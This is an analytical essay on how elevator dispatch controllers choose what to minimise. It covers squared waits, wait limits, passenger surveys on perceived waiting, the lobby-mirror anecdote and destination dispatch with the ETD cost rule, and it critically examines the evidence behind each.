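In both patents, the controller squares a single predicted wait, although the real wait depends on where other passengers are going. Suppose car X will arrive in exactly 30 seconds, while car Y is equally likely to take 10 seconds or 50. Both have an expected wait of 30 seconds, which gives 900 when squared. But the average squared wait is 900 for car X and (100 + 2,500)/2 = 1,300 for car Y. The difference of 400 is the variance of car Y's wait, which the controller leaves out if it squares the expected wait. Brand and Nikovski warn that a controller could reduce the squares of expected waits and still produce "some spectacularly long waits".

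Their method, developed at Mitsubishi's research laboratory, works backwards along the paths a car might take. At each point, the remaining wait is the time to the next point, Δ, plus the wait after that, r, and its square is Δ² + 2Δr + r². The controller has already calculated the averages of r and r² for the later points, so it can use them to find the average square for each possible next move, then weight that by the move's probability. This avoids listing every combination of destinations. The same approach works for higher powers, and sums of powers can approximate other smooth curves, so engineers don't have to use the square.

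Brand and Nikovski compared two otherwise identical controllers in simulations of three buildings, with 10, 15 and 20 floors. They varied the traffic pattern and the arrival rate, and ran each controller for 360 simulated hours:

| What the controller minimised | Average wait | Variance of waits | Waits over 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wait | 24.8 s | 878 s² | 9.0% |
| Expected squared wait | 23.6 s | 589 s² | 7.8% |

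Squaring the waiting times made long waits rarer, as intended, but it also lowered the average. No other controller could have beaten the first one if it had minimised the average over the whole hour, but it considered only the people already waiting. Nikovski and Brand (2003) had acknowledged in *Decision-Theoretic Group Elevator Scheduling* that this ignores the effect of each decision on later passengers, though they expected it to do little harm. Squaring may have left the cars better placed for new arrivals. Brand and Nikovski did not test that explanation, but their results show that pursuing a different objective can produce a lower average wait than trying to minimise the average directly.

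### Squares or a 60-second limit

The share of passengers who wait more than 60 seconds is much easier to explain to a building owner than a sum of squared waiting times. In the simulations, the average squared wait fell from 1,737 to 1,273 square seconds, a unit that means little to passengers.

The share of waits over a minute is a flawed objective, though, because it treats a 5-second wait the same as a 55-second one, and a 61-second wait the same as a 180-second one. Once a passenger has waited a minute, sending a car doesn't improve the score, so the controller would do better to help someone who has waited 50 seconds. If waiting times are squared instead, a passenger becomes more urgent with every second. Umeda and colleagues had already objected that giving priority to waits beyond a fixed time made control inaccurate.

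David Sirag proposed a limit anyway, in a separate application filed six weeks before the one with Valk. *Elevator dispatching with guaranteed time performance using real-time service allocation* (Sirag, 2006) describes a controller that doesn't assign cars to calls. A car reaching a floor where someone is waiting stops only if a rider wants to get out there or if no other car can answer the call within the limit. If no car can meet the limit, the controller raises it to the shortest wait available so that the caller is still served.

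Sirag based this design on another "discovery", that giving somewhat poor service all the time leaves enough slack to prevent the worst waits. His account of the method includes no data to support this. Under his limit, waits of 5 and 55 seconds count the same, whereas the fourth power in his patent with Valk gives the longer wait 14,641 times the penalty.

A controller can also minimise the average wait while trying to keep every passenger's expected wait below a set limit, as Brand and Nikovski describe. They can also calculate the longest wait an assignment might cause, so the controller can avoid assignments that might strand somebody. An owner can understand and debate a 90-second limit more easily than a value for K₁.

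Otis now lets customers set the trade-off between average and long waits. In *Next Generation Dispatching at Otis*, Morales and Hsu describe software that adjusts hundreds of dispatching parameters on a virtual copy of the building's elevators. For the morning rush in one office building, parameters tuned for waiting time improved both measures, cutting the average wait from 14.9 seconds to 11.9 and the share of passengers waiting more than a minute from 1.06% to 0.37%.

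## Passenger surveys, a timed experiment and the mirror story

Elevator engineers often defended their formulas with claims about how waiting feels. Valk and Sirag, for instance, wrote that time on the landing seems longer than time in the car. The idea was almost twenty years old when they filed their patent. In *The Psychology of Waiting Lines*, Maister (1985) had told managers of restaurants, airlines and clinics that mathematicians had studied how long people queue but had largely neglected how queuing feels.

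Maister started from the formula S = P − E, in which a customer's satisfaction equals the service she perceives minus the service she expected. A passenger who expects to wait 20 seconds and feels she has waited 40 will be annoyed, while one who expected a minute may be pleased. If Maister is right, no function of waiting time alone, squared or not, can measure annoyance, because annoyance depends on how long the wait feels and how long the passenger expected it to be.

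Maister added eight propositions. He wrote that a wait feels longer when people have nothing to do, when nobody has begun to serve them, when they are anxious or alone, when they don't know how long the wait will last or why they are waiting, and when others seem to be jumping the queue. He also wrote that people will wait longer for something they value more.

Maister offered all this for researchers to test, and supported it mostly with anecdotes and appeals to common experience. One of his better examples came from a walk-in clinic he had studied, which started having a nurse meet each patient, write down the symptoms and decide who should treat the patient. He gave no figures, but reported that patients got to a doctor or nurse practitioner no sooner than before, and that surveys found them pleased with the "reduced waiting times". Maister thought they felt that the clinic had already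 begun to attend to them.

### Two ways to spend a minute

Smith and Gerstenmeyer (2013), who both worked for the manufacturer ThyssenKrupp, applied these ideas to elevators in *A review of Waiting Time, Journey Time and Quality of Service*. They argued that some seconds are more "painful" than others. In their view, walking to a car that the system has already announced is less painful than standing still because it gives the passenger something to do. Time spent stopped at other people's floors is more painful than time spent moving, and each extra stop is more painful than the last. Their claim about stops relied on a 1977 book by Barney and Dos Santos, who had observed that passengers grow impatient when a car makes many stops.

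Smith and Gerstenmeyer then asked how a controller should choose between two journeys that both take 60 seconds. One has a 30-second wait and a 30-second ride, the other a 15-second wait and a 45-second ride. The shorter wait seemed the better choice to them, but they left the question open when its ride was lengthened to 50 seconds. That journey saves 15 seconds of waiting and adds 20 of riding, so it is better only if a second of waiting is more than a third worse than a second of riding. They had no estimate of how much worse waiting is.

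Another of their examples favors the longer wait. They compared a 2-second wait and a 58-second ride with a 10-second wait and a 50-second ride. They suggested that the 10-second wait may bother passengers no more than the 2-second one, because people expect to wait a little for an elevator, while the 58-second ride may well be worse than the 50-second one. Powell and Williams had penalized very early arrivals because of a similar belief, and had no data for it either.

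Smith and Gerstenmeyer also proposed a countdown display on the landing, like those in subway stations. If a car is predicted to arrive in 10 seconds, they thought it wise to display 15, so that it comes sooner than passengers expect. Maister describes restaurants that likewise overstate the wait for a table. The advice follows from S = P − E, since lowering what people expect raises S, just as improving the service does.

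That makes S risky to optimize. If engineers scored a controller on S and also let it run the display, it could do well by showing 60 seconds for every call, without sending a car any sooner. Regular passengers would presumably learn to discount the number, and the display would then be of little use to them. Maister complained that pilots who keep announcing "only a few more minutes" are not being honest with passengers, but he saw nothing wrong with the restaurants' padded estimates.

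### The 2016 survey

Smith and Gerstenmeyer ended by calling for research to measure the pain of each part of a trip, and Gerstenmeyer then helped carry some out. In *Your Lift Journey*, Bird, Peters and colleagues (2016) put five questions to 278 online volunteers reached by email and social media.

Bird and colleagues first showed people short animations of four parts of a trip: waiting, travelling, a first stop for other passengers and a second stop. People rated each part by picking one of four faces, from happy to sad. Travelling got the happiest ratings, followed by waiting, the first stop and the second stop. The researchers concluded that intermediate stops bother people more than waiting does.

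Their statistics support only part of this. They write that all the pairs of ratings differ significantly, but their table gives p = 0.975 for waiting against the first stop, which would mean no evidence of a difference. That value may be a misprint, because they describe the typical feeling about waiting as positive and about the first stop as negative. The second stop did rate clearly worse than waiting (p < 0.001).

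The next question offered three journeys of 60 seconds each. About 257 people answered:

| Wait | Ride | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 58 s | 13% |
| 15 s | 45 s | 44% |
| 30 s | 30 s | 44% |

Smith and Gerstenmeyer preferred 15 + 45 to 30 + 30, but here it was at best equally popular. The option with the shortest wait was by far the least popular, so a controller that minimized only waiting time would have picked a journey that 87% of these people didn't want.

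A formula that counts each second of waiting at one fixed rate and each second of riding at another doesn't fit the answers either. Because the total is always 60 seconds, it ranks the 2-second wait best if waiting is worse and the 30-second wait best if riding is worse. It never ranks the 15-second wait best, yet 44% chose it. Their choice makes sense if each extra second of waiting or riding is harder to bear than the one before. Suppose a person's discomfort is k × wait² + ride², where k is the weight given to waiting. That person will choose the 30-second wait if k is below about 1.7, the 15-second wait if k is between 1.7 and 6, and the 2-second wait if k is higher.

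So the survey fits a penalty that steepens as times get longer, as long as the formula includes the ride as well as the wait and people differ widely in how they weigh the two. Other steepening curves would fit as well as the square. Some people may also have simply chosen the middle option.

Bird and colleagues then offered everyone a journey that was 10 seconds shorter overall but had a longer wait:

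| Earlier choice (wait + ride) | Alternative | Kept the earlier choice | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 + 45 s | 30 + 20 s | 68% | 32% |
| 30 + 30 s | 40 + 10 s | 52% | 48% |
| 2 + 58 s | 15 + 35 s | 47% | 53% |

They called all three majorities significant, but they seem to have run the wrong test. Their t value for the top row, 29.67, is exactly what results from coding the two answers as 1 and 2 and testing whether the average differs from zero, which it must. The middle row is close to an even split, and the majority in the bottom row is about 16 people out of 30. Only the majority in the top row, about 75 people to 36, is too large to attribute to chance. Most people in that row would rather arrive 10 seconds later than wait 15 seconds longer.

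Another question added stops to the choices, which were a 40-second wait with no stops, 30 seconds with one, 15 seconds with two and 2 seconds with four, again with 60 seconds in total. People who had earlier chosen to wait 15 seconds now typically chose 30 seconds and one stop, and those who had chosen 2 seconds typically chose 15 seconds and two stops. Bird and colleagues inferred that people will wait longer to avoid stops, even when they won't wait longer to arrive sooner.

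Three of these journeys had the same times as before, so the mention of stops probably caused much of the shift. But the new 40-second option may also have made 30 seconds look less extreme. No two journeys differed only in the number of stops, so we can't tell from the answers how many seconds of waiting a stop is worth. An engineer would need that number to write the separate term for stops that Bird and colleagues recommend.

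The trips were also imaginary, and the volunteers may not resemble the people who use any particular building. Bird and colleagues mention a study of drivers in which people who read about delays answered differently from people who sat through them in a simulator. They point out that their volunteers could compare whole journeys before choosing. A passenger waiting on a landing doesn't know that a longer wait will bring a direct ride.

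### Thirty people and 1,440 rides

Shiomi and colleagues (2025), in *How long is too long?*, paid 30 participants to make 48 trips each in a real elevator, in groups of five, in a four-storey laboratory building. After every ride, the participants let the next car go and took the one after. They could not use phones or watches, or talk to one another. They wrote down how long each wait and each ride had seemed, and how stressful it had been from 0 to 10, while cameras recorded the actual times.

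Participants underestimated both waits and rides, whereas an earlier study of transit stops had found that people overestimated waits. Shiomi and colleagues suggest that their participants underestimated the times because they had little else to do and knew in advance that they would have to estimate them. They also concede that some may have counted silently. People on their way to a meeting might well judge the time differently.

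Perceived time predicted stress better than clock time did. The researchers compared the two with the Akaike information criterion, which measures how well a model fits, with a penalty for complexity. Lower scores are better. For waiting, perceived time scored 5,490 and clock time 5,768. For riding, the scores were 5,252 and 5,610. Each person wrote down their estimate of the time and their stress together, so a bad mood could have raised both, which may explain part of the gap.

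*How long is too long?* gives two fitted equations, with perceived times in seconds:

stress of waiting = 1.87 + 0.06 × perceived wait

stress of riding = 0.45 + 0.10 × perceived ride + 0.22 × number of people in the car

Both equations are linear in time, so the sixtieth second adds as much stress as the first. Umeda and colleagues designed their controller on the assumption that it doesn't. The equations are weak evidence against that assumption, because Shiomi and colleagues fitted a straight line and reported no test of a curve. They also warn that a four-storey building can't reproduce the longer waits of a tall one.

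According to the waiting equation, a wait that feels like a minute produces a stress of about 5.5, just above the middle of the scale. Shiomi and colleagues compare this with the watchmaker Citizen's web survey of 400 people, in which 66.5% said they felt stressed if they waited more than a minute for an elevator.

The two equations also complicate the idea that waiting is worse than riding. With two people in the car, the comparison depends on the length:

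| Perceived time | Stress of waiting | Stress of riding |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 25 s | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 45 s | 4.6 | 5.4 |

Shiomi and colleagues say that their equations support the earlier finding that passengers prefer a longer ride to a longer wait. But in those equations, waiting is more stressful than riding only up to about 25 seconds; beyond that, riding is. A controller also has to choose whether to lengthen the wait or the ride, and an extra second of riding adds 0.10 to the stress score, compared with 0.06 for waiting. If one adds the two scores and treats clock time as perceived time, the best of the three journeys in the 2016 survey is a 30-second wait with a 30-second ride, and the worst is a 2-second wait with a 58-second ride.

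In answer to the last question of that survey, however, people said on average that they would like to spend less time waiting than riding. The two studies give conflicting evidence about the ratio that Smith and Gerstenmeyer wanted someone to measure. An engineer who wanted to use the equations would also have to convert clock seconds into perceived seconds, which the controller cannot observe.

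### Where the mirror story comes from

If stress depends on perceived time, a building owner might reduce passengers' stress without changing the elevators. Shiomi and colleagues suggest putting mirrors or televisions in the lobby, and cite a story that management teachers have told for decades. In the story, people complain about slow elevators that the engineers can't speed up, and the complaints stop after somebody hangs mirrors in the lobby.

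The oldest printed version of the mirror story that later writers cite is in *Management of Service Operations*, a 1978 textbook by Sasser, Olsen and Wyckoff. In the passage, which Maister quotes, guests of a "well-known hotel group" complained about excessive waits, and after a study of the elevators someone suggested mirrors near where guests waited. People checked their appearance and complained much less, "although the actual wait for the elevators was unchanged". The passage doesn't name the hotel or give a year or a number of complaints. In *Do mirrors decrease perceived waiting time*, Pål GD asked a forum for sceptics whether any of it had happened, and none of the answers cited a source older than the textbook.

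The best-known version of the mirror story is by Russell Ackoff, a pioneer of operations research, the use of mathematics to improve how organisations run. Benjamin (2020), in *Ackoff’s lift and Rory Sutherland’s fantasy…*, reproduces it from Ackoff's 1999 book *Re-creating the Corporation*. Tenants of a large office building complain about the elevators. Consultants consider extra elevators, faster ones and computer controls, and declare the problem unsolvable. A young psychologist in the building's personnel department decides that the tenants are bored and suggests mirrors. The complaints stop, and some tenants congratulate the management on the improved service.

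Other versions change the details. In a book excerpt in Signal v. Noise's *Defining the problem of elevator waiting times* (2008), the building is in New York and tenants are threatening to break their leases. The Washington Post sets the story in 1950s Manhattan and makes the mirrors floor-to-ceiling. A reader's letter in Joel on Software's *More about elevators* (2007) moves it to a San Francisco hotel and credits a company that employed the reader's friend, a programmer. In INFORMS's *Russ Ackoff’s Parable* (2010), a column written as an invented lunchtime conversation, the hero is a young analyst, and one character says that "nobody now knows who that guy was".

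One commenter on Signal v. Noise remembered reading the story in the late 1960s in the work of Edward de Bono, who popularised lateral thinking. The commenter didn't name a book, but that date would make the story about a decade older than the textbook. Another commenter had heard that a mirror salesperson came up with the idea.

The story is therefore weak evidence. Something like it may well have happened, perhaps more than once, but none of these versions names a building or gives the number of complaints before and after the mirrors were installed. Repetition has made the story look better supported than it is. Smith and Gerstenmeyer's source for their advice on mirrors is a post on the blog Shmula, which lists most of Maister's propositions. Shiomi and colleagues cite the 1978 textbook as a study in which mirrors reduced perceived waiting time, but the passage Maister quotes from it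 mentions only complaints.

### What the mirrors changed

Ackoff told the story in praise of the psychologist. The engineers had treated the length of the wait as the problem, when people actually minded having nothing to do while they waited. On this reading, the mirrors served the tenants' real goal, and waiting time was only a proxy for it. Faster elevators would have cost the owner far more to relieve the same boredom.

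Other readers saw the mirrors as a trick. On Signal v. Noise, Michael Moncur objected that the tenants had asked for faster elevators, and joked that he would put a small game on his next slow website instead of fixing it. The mirrors did not shorten the wait. If 1,000 people each take four trips a day and wait an extra minute each time, they lose about 67 hours a day in total, with or without mirrors. Someone who is late for a meeting is just as late, and a blind passenger gains nothing. In Ackoff's version, the tenants praised the better service, which means they believed something false about a building they were paying to use.

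The choice between these readings depends on facts the story leaves out, above all how long people waited. If they waited 40 seconds, boredom was probably most of the harm, but if they waited five minutes, they were losing time they could have used. David Andersen, another commenter, asked why the building couldn't have both faster elevators and mirrors. According to the book excerpt, the building was too old for any engineering solution to be worth the money. In that case the tenants lost nothing by getting mirrors, and the wait became more pleasant, which is a good reason to hang them even if they aren't a repair.

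The number of complaints can't show which reading is right, because it would fall on either one. It would also fall if tenants decided that complaining was useless, or moved out. Bird and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers lengthened an elevator's door delay and significantly more people took the stairs. People on the stairs don't press a hall button, so the controller has no record of their frustration, and they may have less reason to complain about waiting. Worse service could therefore reduce complaints and, because fewer people would use the elevator, shorten the average wait.

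Engineers also learn from complaints that an objective is wrong. Powell and Williams wrote their 1993 formula because Otis's customers had complained about rare long waits. If mirrors had kept those passengers content, cars might have kept passing the same floors, and Otis would have had less reason to investigate. An owner who hangs mirrors can guard against this by continuing to log wait times and by surveying a sample of passengers about the service instead of counting complaints.

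Logging matters more if one system controls both the cars and the screens that distract waiting passengers. Shiomi and colleagues imagine an elevator system that tracks passengers, picks out the most frustrated and changes what its screens show according to their age, gender and demeanour. If engineers scored such a system on predicted stress, it could improve its score by sending cars sooner or by showing something more absorbing, and changing the screen would usually be easier. Engineers could avoid this problem by scoring the dispatcher on measured waiting time and judging the screens separately.

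## Destination dispatch: a longer wait for a shorter journey

Many people in the 2016 survey said they would wait longer to avoid stops on the way, and manufacturers were already selling elevators that make this trade-off. In *destination dispatch*, passengers enter their floor on a keypad or touchscreen at the landing, and the controller immediately assigns them a car. Because it receives their destinations before they board, it can put people bound for the same floor in the same car.

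Leo Port, an engineer in Sydney, described the idea in an Australian patent application in 1961. According to *ETD Algorithm with Destination Dispatch and Booster Options* (Smith and Peters, 2002), Port believed that up and down buttons confused passengers, and he wanted to prevent their mistakes as well as group them. Two Sydney buildings installed his system, but engineers still built control logic from relays, which made it difficult to optimise, as Peters notes in *Understanding the Benefits and Limitations of Destination Dispatch*.

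Destination dispatch became generally available only around 1990, when the manufacturer Schindler introduced its Miconic 10. Schindler had installed about 600 such systems in North America by the time NPR's *Smart Elevators* reported on the eight Miconic 10 elevators in New York's Hearst Tower. The way passengers use these systems has changed little since. *What is destination control and how do you use it?* (Elevate Dispatch, 2025) describes a current product on which passengers touch a floor on a screen, which points them towards a car. Hoshino, Hatori and colleagues explain that passengers using Hitachi's version can also register a floor as they pass through the security gate.

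### Twelve passengers and two cars

Suppose twelve people are standing in a lobby, two going to each of the six floors above. Car A is opening its doors, and car B will arrive in 20 seconds. Each car holds eight people, takes 2 seconds to pass a floor and spends 10 seconds at each stop. This example ignores boarding time in the lobby to keep the arithmetic short.

Suppose twelve people are waiting for an elevator, two for each floor from 1 to 6. In a conventional building, the first eight get into car A and the other four take car B. Car A could then stop at all six floors, and car B at floors 2, 3, 4 and 5. With destination dispatch, the controller can send everyone for floors 1 to 3 to car A and everyone for floors 4 to 6 to car B, so each car stops at only three floors.

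| | First car available | Grouped by floor |
|---|---|---|
| Stops above the lobby | 10 | 6 |
| Average wait | 6.7 s | 10.0 s |
| Average ride | 28.7 s | 17.0 s |
| Average journey | 35.3 s | 27.0 s |
| Car A is back in the lobby after | 84 s | 42 s |
| Car B is back in the lobby after | 80 s | 74 s |

Four people who could have boarded car A immediately now wait 20 seconds for car B. They avoid three stops, which saves 30 seconds, so they arrive 10 seconds sooner. If car B were more than 30 seconds away, they would arrive later than if they had taken car A. A controller that minimised only the waits of these twelve people would fill car A instead of grouping them by destination.

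Grouping also brings the cars back to the lobby sooner, which matters most when the building is busy. In a simulated morning rush, Peters raised the demand every five minutes until the elevators could no longer keep up. With conventional buttons, queues began to grow rapidly at 95 people per five minutes. With destination dispatch, the same cars comfortably handled more than 110. In another simulated morning rush, Hoshino and colleagues found up to 50% more capacity and about 30% less waiting than with Hitachi's older method. Grouping can therefore shorten waits when queues would otherwise grow, but passengers who let a car go have less to gain when the elevators have capacity to spare.

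The advantage shrinks at lunchtime, when people travel in both directions and fewer of them share both a starting floor and a destination. In Peters's lunchtime simulation, with the same volume of traffic, the two systems performed about equally well. The conventional controller could keep reassigning calls, whereas a destination controller has to make each assignment final at once, as under instantaneous car assignment.

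### Estimated time to destination

ThyssenKrupp's older controllers sent whichever car could reach the caller first. The company's engineer Rory Smith patented a replacement in *Method and apparatus for assigning new hall calls* (Smith, 2002). He and Peters then developed it into a full destination system, called ETD for *estimated time to destination*. For each car e, the controller calculates

total cost of car e = ETDₑ + SDFₑ,₁ + SDFₑ,₂ + … + SDFₑ,ₙ

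ETDₑ is the new passenger's expected journey time in that car, including the wait. Each SDF, or *system degradation factor*, is how many seconds the new passenger would delay one of the n people already waiting for the car or riding in it. The system assigns the passenger to the car with the lowest total.

Smith and Peters illustrate the rule with a passenger called Fred, who wants to go from floor 7 to floor 2. Car 1 first has to let Anna out at floor 8. Car 2 is taking Simon to floor 6, and car 3 is taking eight people to floor 1.

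| Car | Fred's wait | Fred's ride | Delay to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 s | 25 s | 0 s | 50 s |
| 2 | 10 s | 35 s | 10 s | 55 s |
| 3 | 5 s | 25 s | 160 s | 190 s |

The older method would send car 3 because it is nearest, but its eight riders would each lose 10 seconds when Fred got in and another 10 when he got out. ETD sends car 1 instead, which makes Fred's journey 50 seconds rather than 30 but saves the eight people in car 3 a total of 160 seconds.

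The same rule groups passengers who share a destination without a separate instruction. If a car is already going to stop at floor 12, another passenger for floor 12 adds no stop there, which gives that car an advantage over one that would have to add the stop.

Smith and Peters tested ETD in a simulated 18-storey building with six cars and 50 people on each floor. They plotted average waiting time and average transit time as separate bars but didn't print the values. They reported "dramatic" improvements in journey time from grouping in the morning rush and a less significant effect at lunchtime. Their only comment on waiting was that passengers may wait longer, because the next car to stop isn't necessarily theirs. ThyssenKrupp employed Smith and contracted Peters to provide the simulation software, so both had a stake in the product, though they openly reported where it helped little.

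### Complaints from named buildings

Port had hoped to make elevators less confusing, but many passengers found the later systems harder to understand. Techdirt's *Did The Elevator Need A UI Redesign?* (2005) describes how bloggers at a conference reacted to the elevators in the New York Marriott Marquis, which devoted a television channel to explaining them. One reader complained that passengers couldn't change their minds after boarding. The reader added that passengers whose assigned car was full had to enter their floor again and watch other cars come and go.

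Another reader thought hotels were the wrong place for such a system because most guests would be using it for the first time. Peters makes a similar distinction, estimating that office workers adapt within a few days. A vice president at Hearst told NPR that people adjust quickly, although his company had chosen the system.

The Sunday Post reported that staff and visitors at the new South Glasgow University Hospital kept stepping into elevators without first choosing a floor. The cars had no buttons inside, so they carried people wherever other passengers were going. One worker who wanted to go up a single floor described being "lost for nearly half an hour". The health service stationed staff and volunteers in the building to explain the elevators and other new technology, and made short animated films.

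The hospital, since renamed the Queen Elizabeth, drew other complaints. In Care Opinion's *facilities at the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital, Glasgow*, a patient's relative describes a 10-minute wait. Elevator A seemed to be out of order, so the system assigned elevator B, which was full when it arrived. The relative entered the floor again, and the system again assigned B. Another visitor, Neil Stewart, didn't object to the assignments but couldn't understand the recorded voice that announced each floor.

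A visitor to the Swing Space, the California Legislature's temporary offices in Sacramento, had a similar problem. Capitol Weekly's *Everyone hates the Swing Space elevators, but are they really dangerous?* reports that he filmed the touchscreen sending him to elevator E, which was out of order. The state department in charge said it expected "a learning curve".

The department was also replacing four public elevators in the old building with three, on the assumption that destination dispatch would make up the difference. Dispatching can do little for a building with too few elevators. Smith and Peters had warned designers against choosing fewer elevators because of morning-rush performance, since the gain is unlikely to carry over to lunchtime and the evening.

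None of these accounts mentions a change to the dispatching settings or the removal of a system. The documented responses are a television channel, films and people on hand to help, all of which teach passengers to use the existing equipment. None of the accounts gives waiting times before and after. They are not enough to show that complaints from a particular building led engineers to change what its controller minimised.

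### Faults in the buttons and faults in the data

A different objective would not have helped most of these passengers. Someone who boards without choosing a floor can end up on the wrong one whether the controller minimises waiting time, journey time or energy use. A clearer recorded voice would help Stewart equally under any of these objectives.

Putting buttons back in the cars would help people who board the wrong one. An Otis manager told FacilitiesNet that touchpads can go inside the car as well as on the landing, but the magazine reported that cars increasingly have no controls inside. Buttons in the car let riders add stops after boarding, which undoes some of the grouping. Better signs don't have this drawback. Some buildings have indicators that show passengers they are standing at the right car for their floor, which also helps anyone who has forgotten which car they were assigned.

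The broken and full elevators point to a different fault, which is missing information. If the controller has no data showing that a car is out of service, it can assign people to that car while following its objective perfectly. The controller probably registered the Glasgow relative's second attempt as a new passenger who had not waited at all. A rule that gives priority to long waits would not have helped, because the controller had no record of the person's long wait.

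Destination dispatch also depends on everyone making a separate entry. Suppose the eight riders in Fred's car 3 had been colleagues, and only one of them had entered their floor. If nothing corrected the count, the controller would calculate a delay of 20 seconds instead of 160, and car 3's total would fall from 190 to 50, the same as car 1's. To catch this, ETD weighs the car after people board and corrects the number of passengers. But by then the controller has already chosen the car based on one entry, and the car may not have room for everyone.

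Passengers can exaggerate demand too. Smith and Peters describe someone on floor 7 who enters floor 3 repeatedly, correctly assuming that the system may send a car sooner if it detects a queue. The total-cost rule gives five imaginary passengers five times the weight of one real passenger. ETD detects and corrects repeated entries, and also looks for people who call a car but don't board it.

### Reverse journeys

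In a *reverse journey*, a passenger first travels in the wrong direction. Suppose the controller assigns a car to someone on the ground floor going up to floor 4, then assigns the same car to someone beside her going down to the second basement. Both board as soon as the doors open, so one of them has to travel the wrong way first.

In a conventional building, a lantern shows whether the car is going up or down, and passengers going the other way usually stay out. Destination passengers have no reason to look for a lantern, because the system has already assigned them a car. Gerstenmeyer and Peters, in *Reverse Journeys and Destination Control*, note that the controller can often avoid a reverse journey, in which a passenger is first carried the wrong way, by choosing another car. When every possible assignment would cause one, the controller has to either allow it or refuse the call, leaving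 the passenger to try again later.

Engineers had long treated the ban on carrying passengers away from their destinations as a hard constraint. Gerstenmeyer and Peters argue for relaxing it because they think a refusal irritates passengers more than a short trip in the wrong direction. They simulated a full working day in an office building with six cars and 14 floors above two entrance levels. Allowing these reverse journeys reduced the average wait in the worst five minutes by more than 10 seconds.

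That is a large saving, but the figure doesn't account for how people feel when a car sets off the wrong way. This version of ETD counts only the seconds a reverse journey adds, so it would send a passenger the wrong way to save a single second in total, even if the passenger thought the elevator had broken down. Gerstenmeyer and Peters recognised this and proposed that future controllers weigh the drawback of going the wrong way against the time saved, which would turn the old constraint into another term in the objective. They also designed displays that show the order of the stops, so passengers can see that the detour is deliberate.

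Refusals can also distort waiting-time figures. If engineers time waits only from the moment the controller accepts a call, a passenger who was refused three times may appear to have had a short wait. Timing from the first attempt would prevent this, provided the system can link repeated attempts to the same person.

### Changing what the controller minimises

Even with perfect data and clear signs, the original ETD rule could give individuals poor service because it minimized only the total. In *Enhancements to the ETD Dispatcher Algorithm* (Smith and Peters, 2004), ETD's inventors gave an example in which the lowest total comes from giving Fred excellent service by making Anna's worse. ETD had treated every second the same, and they asked whether a second of waiting is worse than a second of riding, and whether the first second of a wait is less painful than the 155th.

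They replaced the plain count of seconds with a "pain index", which can give waiting and riding different weights. In one version, a second of waiting counts three times as much as a second of riding. Applied to Fred's original choice of cars, with each second of riding or delay on board counted as a third, it gives these results:

- Car 1: 25 + 25/3 = 33.3
- Car 2: 10 + (35 + 10)/3 = 25
- Car 3: 5 + (25 + 160)/3 = 66.7

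The controller now sends car 2, and Fred waits 10 seconds instead of 25. The total in ordinary seconds rises from 50 to 55, because Simon loses 10 seconds and Fred saves only 5. When Smith and Peters simulated a heavy lunchtime rush with this weighting, waiting times also fell significantly, while the average journey became slightly longer.

Another version treats the first 10 seconds of waiting and the first 30 seconds of riding as almost painless. After that, each extra second of waiting counts more than the last. Smith and Peters kept the curve from rising too steeply. In an overloaded building, they warned, a very steep curve could make the controller constantly prioritize the oldest call, which would create more old calls. They called the choice of curve subjective and planned to let customers select one or define their own.

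Smith and Peters later tried fixed limits on waiting and riding times. *Method of assigning hall calls based on time thresholds* (Smith and Peters, 2012) cites unnamed studies to suggest that people become impatient after waiting 30 seconds or riding for 90. One version of the method considers only the cars that would keep the new passenger within both limits, then picks the one with the shortest total journey. It would therefore choose a 25-second wait and a 75-second ride over a 35-second wait and a 60-second ride, even though the passenger would arrive 5 seconds later as a result.

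Smith and Peters defended this as giving passengers "the impression that the ride is actually more efficient". Like the mirrors in the lobby, it is meant to improve how the service feels, but unlike them it makes the service slower. It may not even feel better, since studies conflict on whether waiting is worse than riding. The limit also covers only the wait predicted when a new passenger is assigned a car, so someone predicted to wait 28 seconds can still wait 38 if the car makes another stop on the way. Hoshino and colleagues deal with long waits more directly, with a controller that predicts where they will occur and gives those floors priority.

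Longer journeys tie up the cars, so the 2012 method relaxes its limits at busy times. A companion patent, *Method and apparatus for assigning elevator hall calls based on time metrics* (Smith and Peters, 2012), makes the adjustment with a number, h, which rises from 0 when there is no traffic to 1 when the elevators are at full capacity. One formula is

cost = wait + h × ride + delay to others

A second formula also multiplies the delay to others by h. Smith and Peters work through an example with four cars:

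| Car | Wait | Ride | Delay to others | Cost at h = 1 | First formula, h = 0.5 | Second formula, h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0 s | 23.8 s | 10 s | 45.8 | **33.9** | 28.9 |
| B | 19.6 s | 13.8 s | 10 s | **43.4** | 36.5 | 31.5 |
| C | 4.8 s | 23.8 s | 20 s | 48.6 | 36.7 | **26.7** |
| D | 36.4 s | 13.8 s | 0 s | 50.2 | 43.3 | 43.3 |

At full capacity, the controller picks car B and the passenger waits about 20 seconds. In lighter traffic, the first formula picks car A and cuts the wait to 12 seconds, while the second picks car C and cuts it to about 5. The second formula picks car C partly because it gives half as much weight to the two people already riding in it, who would each lose 10 seconds. Smith and Peters offer both formulas as examples and give no evidence about which formula passengers would prefer.

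Otis changed how its destination system groups floors. If a controller groups people by floor in the order they register, one car may have to serve floors 4, 8, 11 and 15. Otis's Compass system uses *contiguous grouping*, giving each car neighbouring floors where possible. In the twelve-passenger example, sending car A to floors 1, 3 and 5 and the other car to 2, 4 and 6 would give the same average wait and ride as the split used there, but car A would have to go up to floor 5 instead of floor 3 and would return to the lobby 8 seconds later.

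Neighbouring stops also leave a longer run in which the car can reach full speed. Elevator World's *The Value of Contiguous Grouping within Destination Dispatching* (2013) gives calculations for a 17-storey building. Grouping people by destination reduces the average number of stops from 11 to 4 and the round trip from 170.6 seconds to 92.6. It raises the share of the population that the elevators can carry in five minutes from 12.4% to 23.8%, and putting neighbouring floors together raises it further, to 25%. (The first percentage fits six cars, although the article describes four.)

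Most of the gain therefore comes from grouping by destination in the first place. The calculation assumes a steady supply of passengers for each group of floors, and it gives no waiting times. In lighter traffic, a strict division by floor could make someone wait for the right car while another car leaves half empty. Compass monitors the traffic and adds more distant floors to a group when strict grouping doesn't suit the traffic.

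## Energy use and the owner's wishes as further goals

Grouping passengers by floor reduces the number of stops, which also saves electricity. Elevator World's *Elevator Group Control Optimal* explains that a car uses more energy while it starts, speeds up and brakes. A building can therefore use less electricity by making fewer runs with more people in each. Energy use also depends on direction, because the counterweight balances a half-full car, so a nearly empty one needs less energy to go up than to come down.

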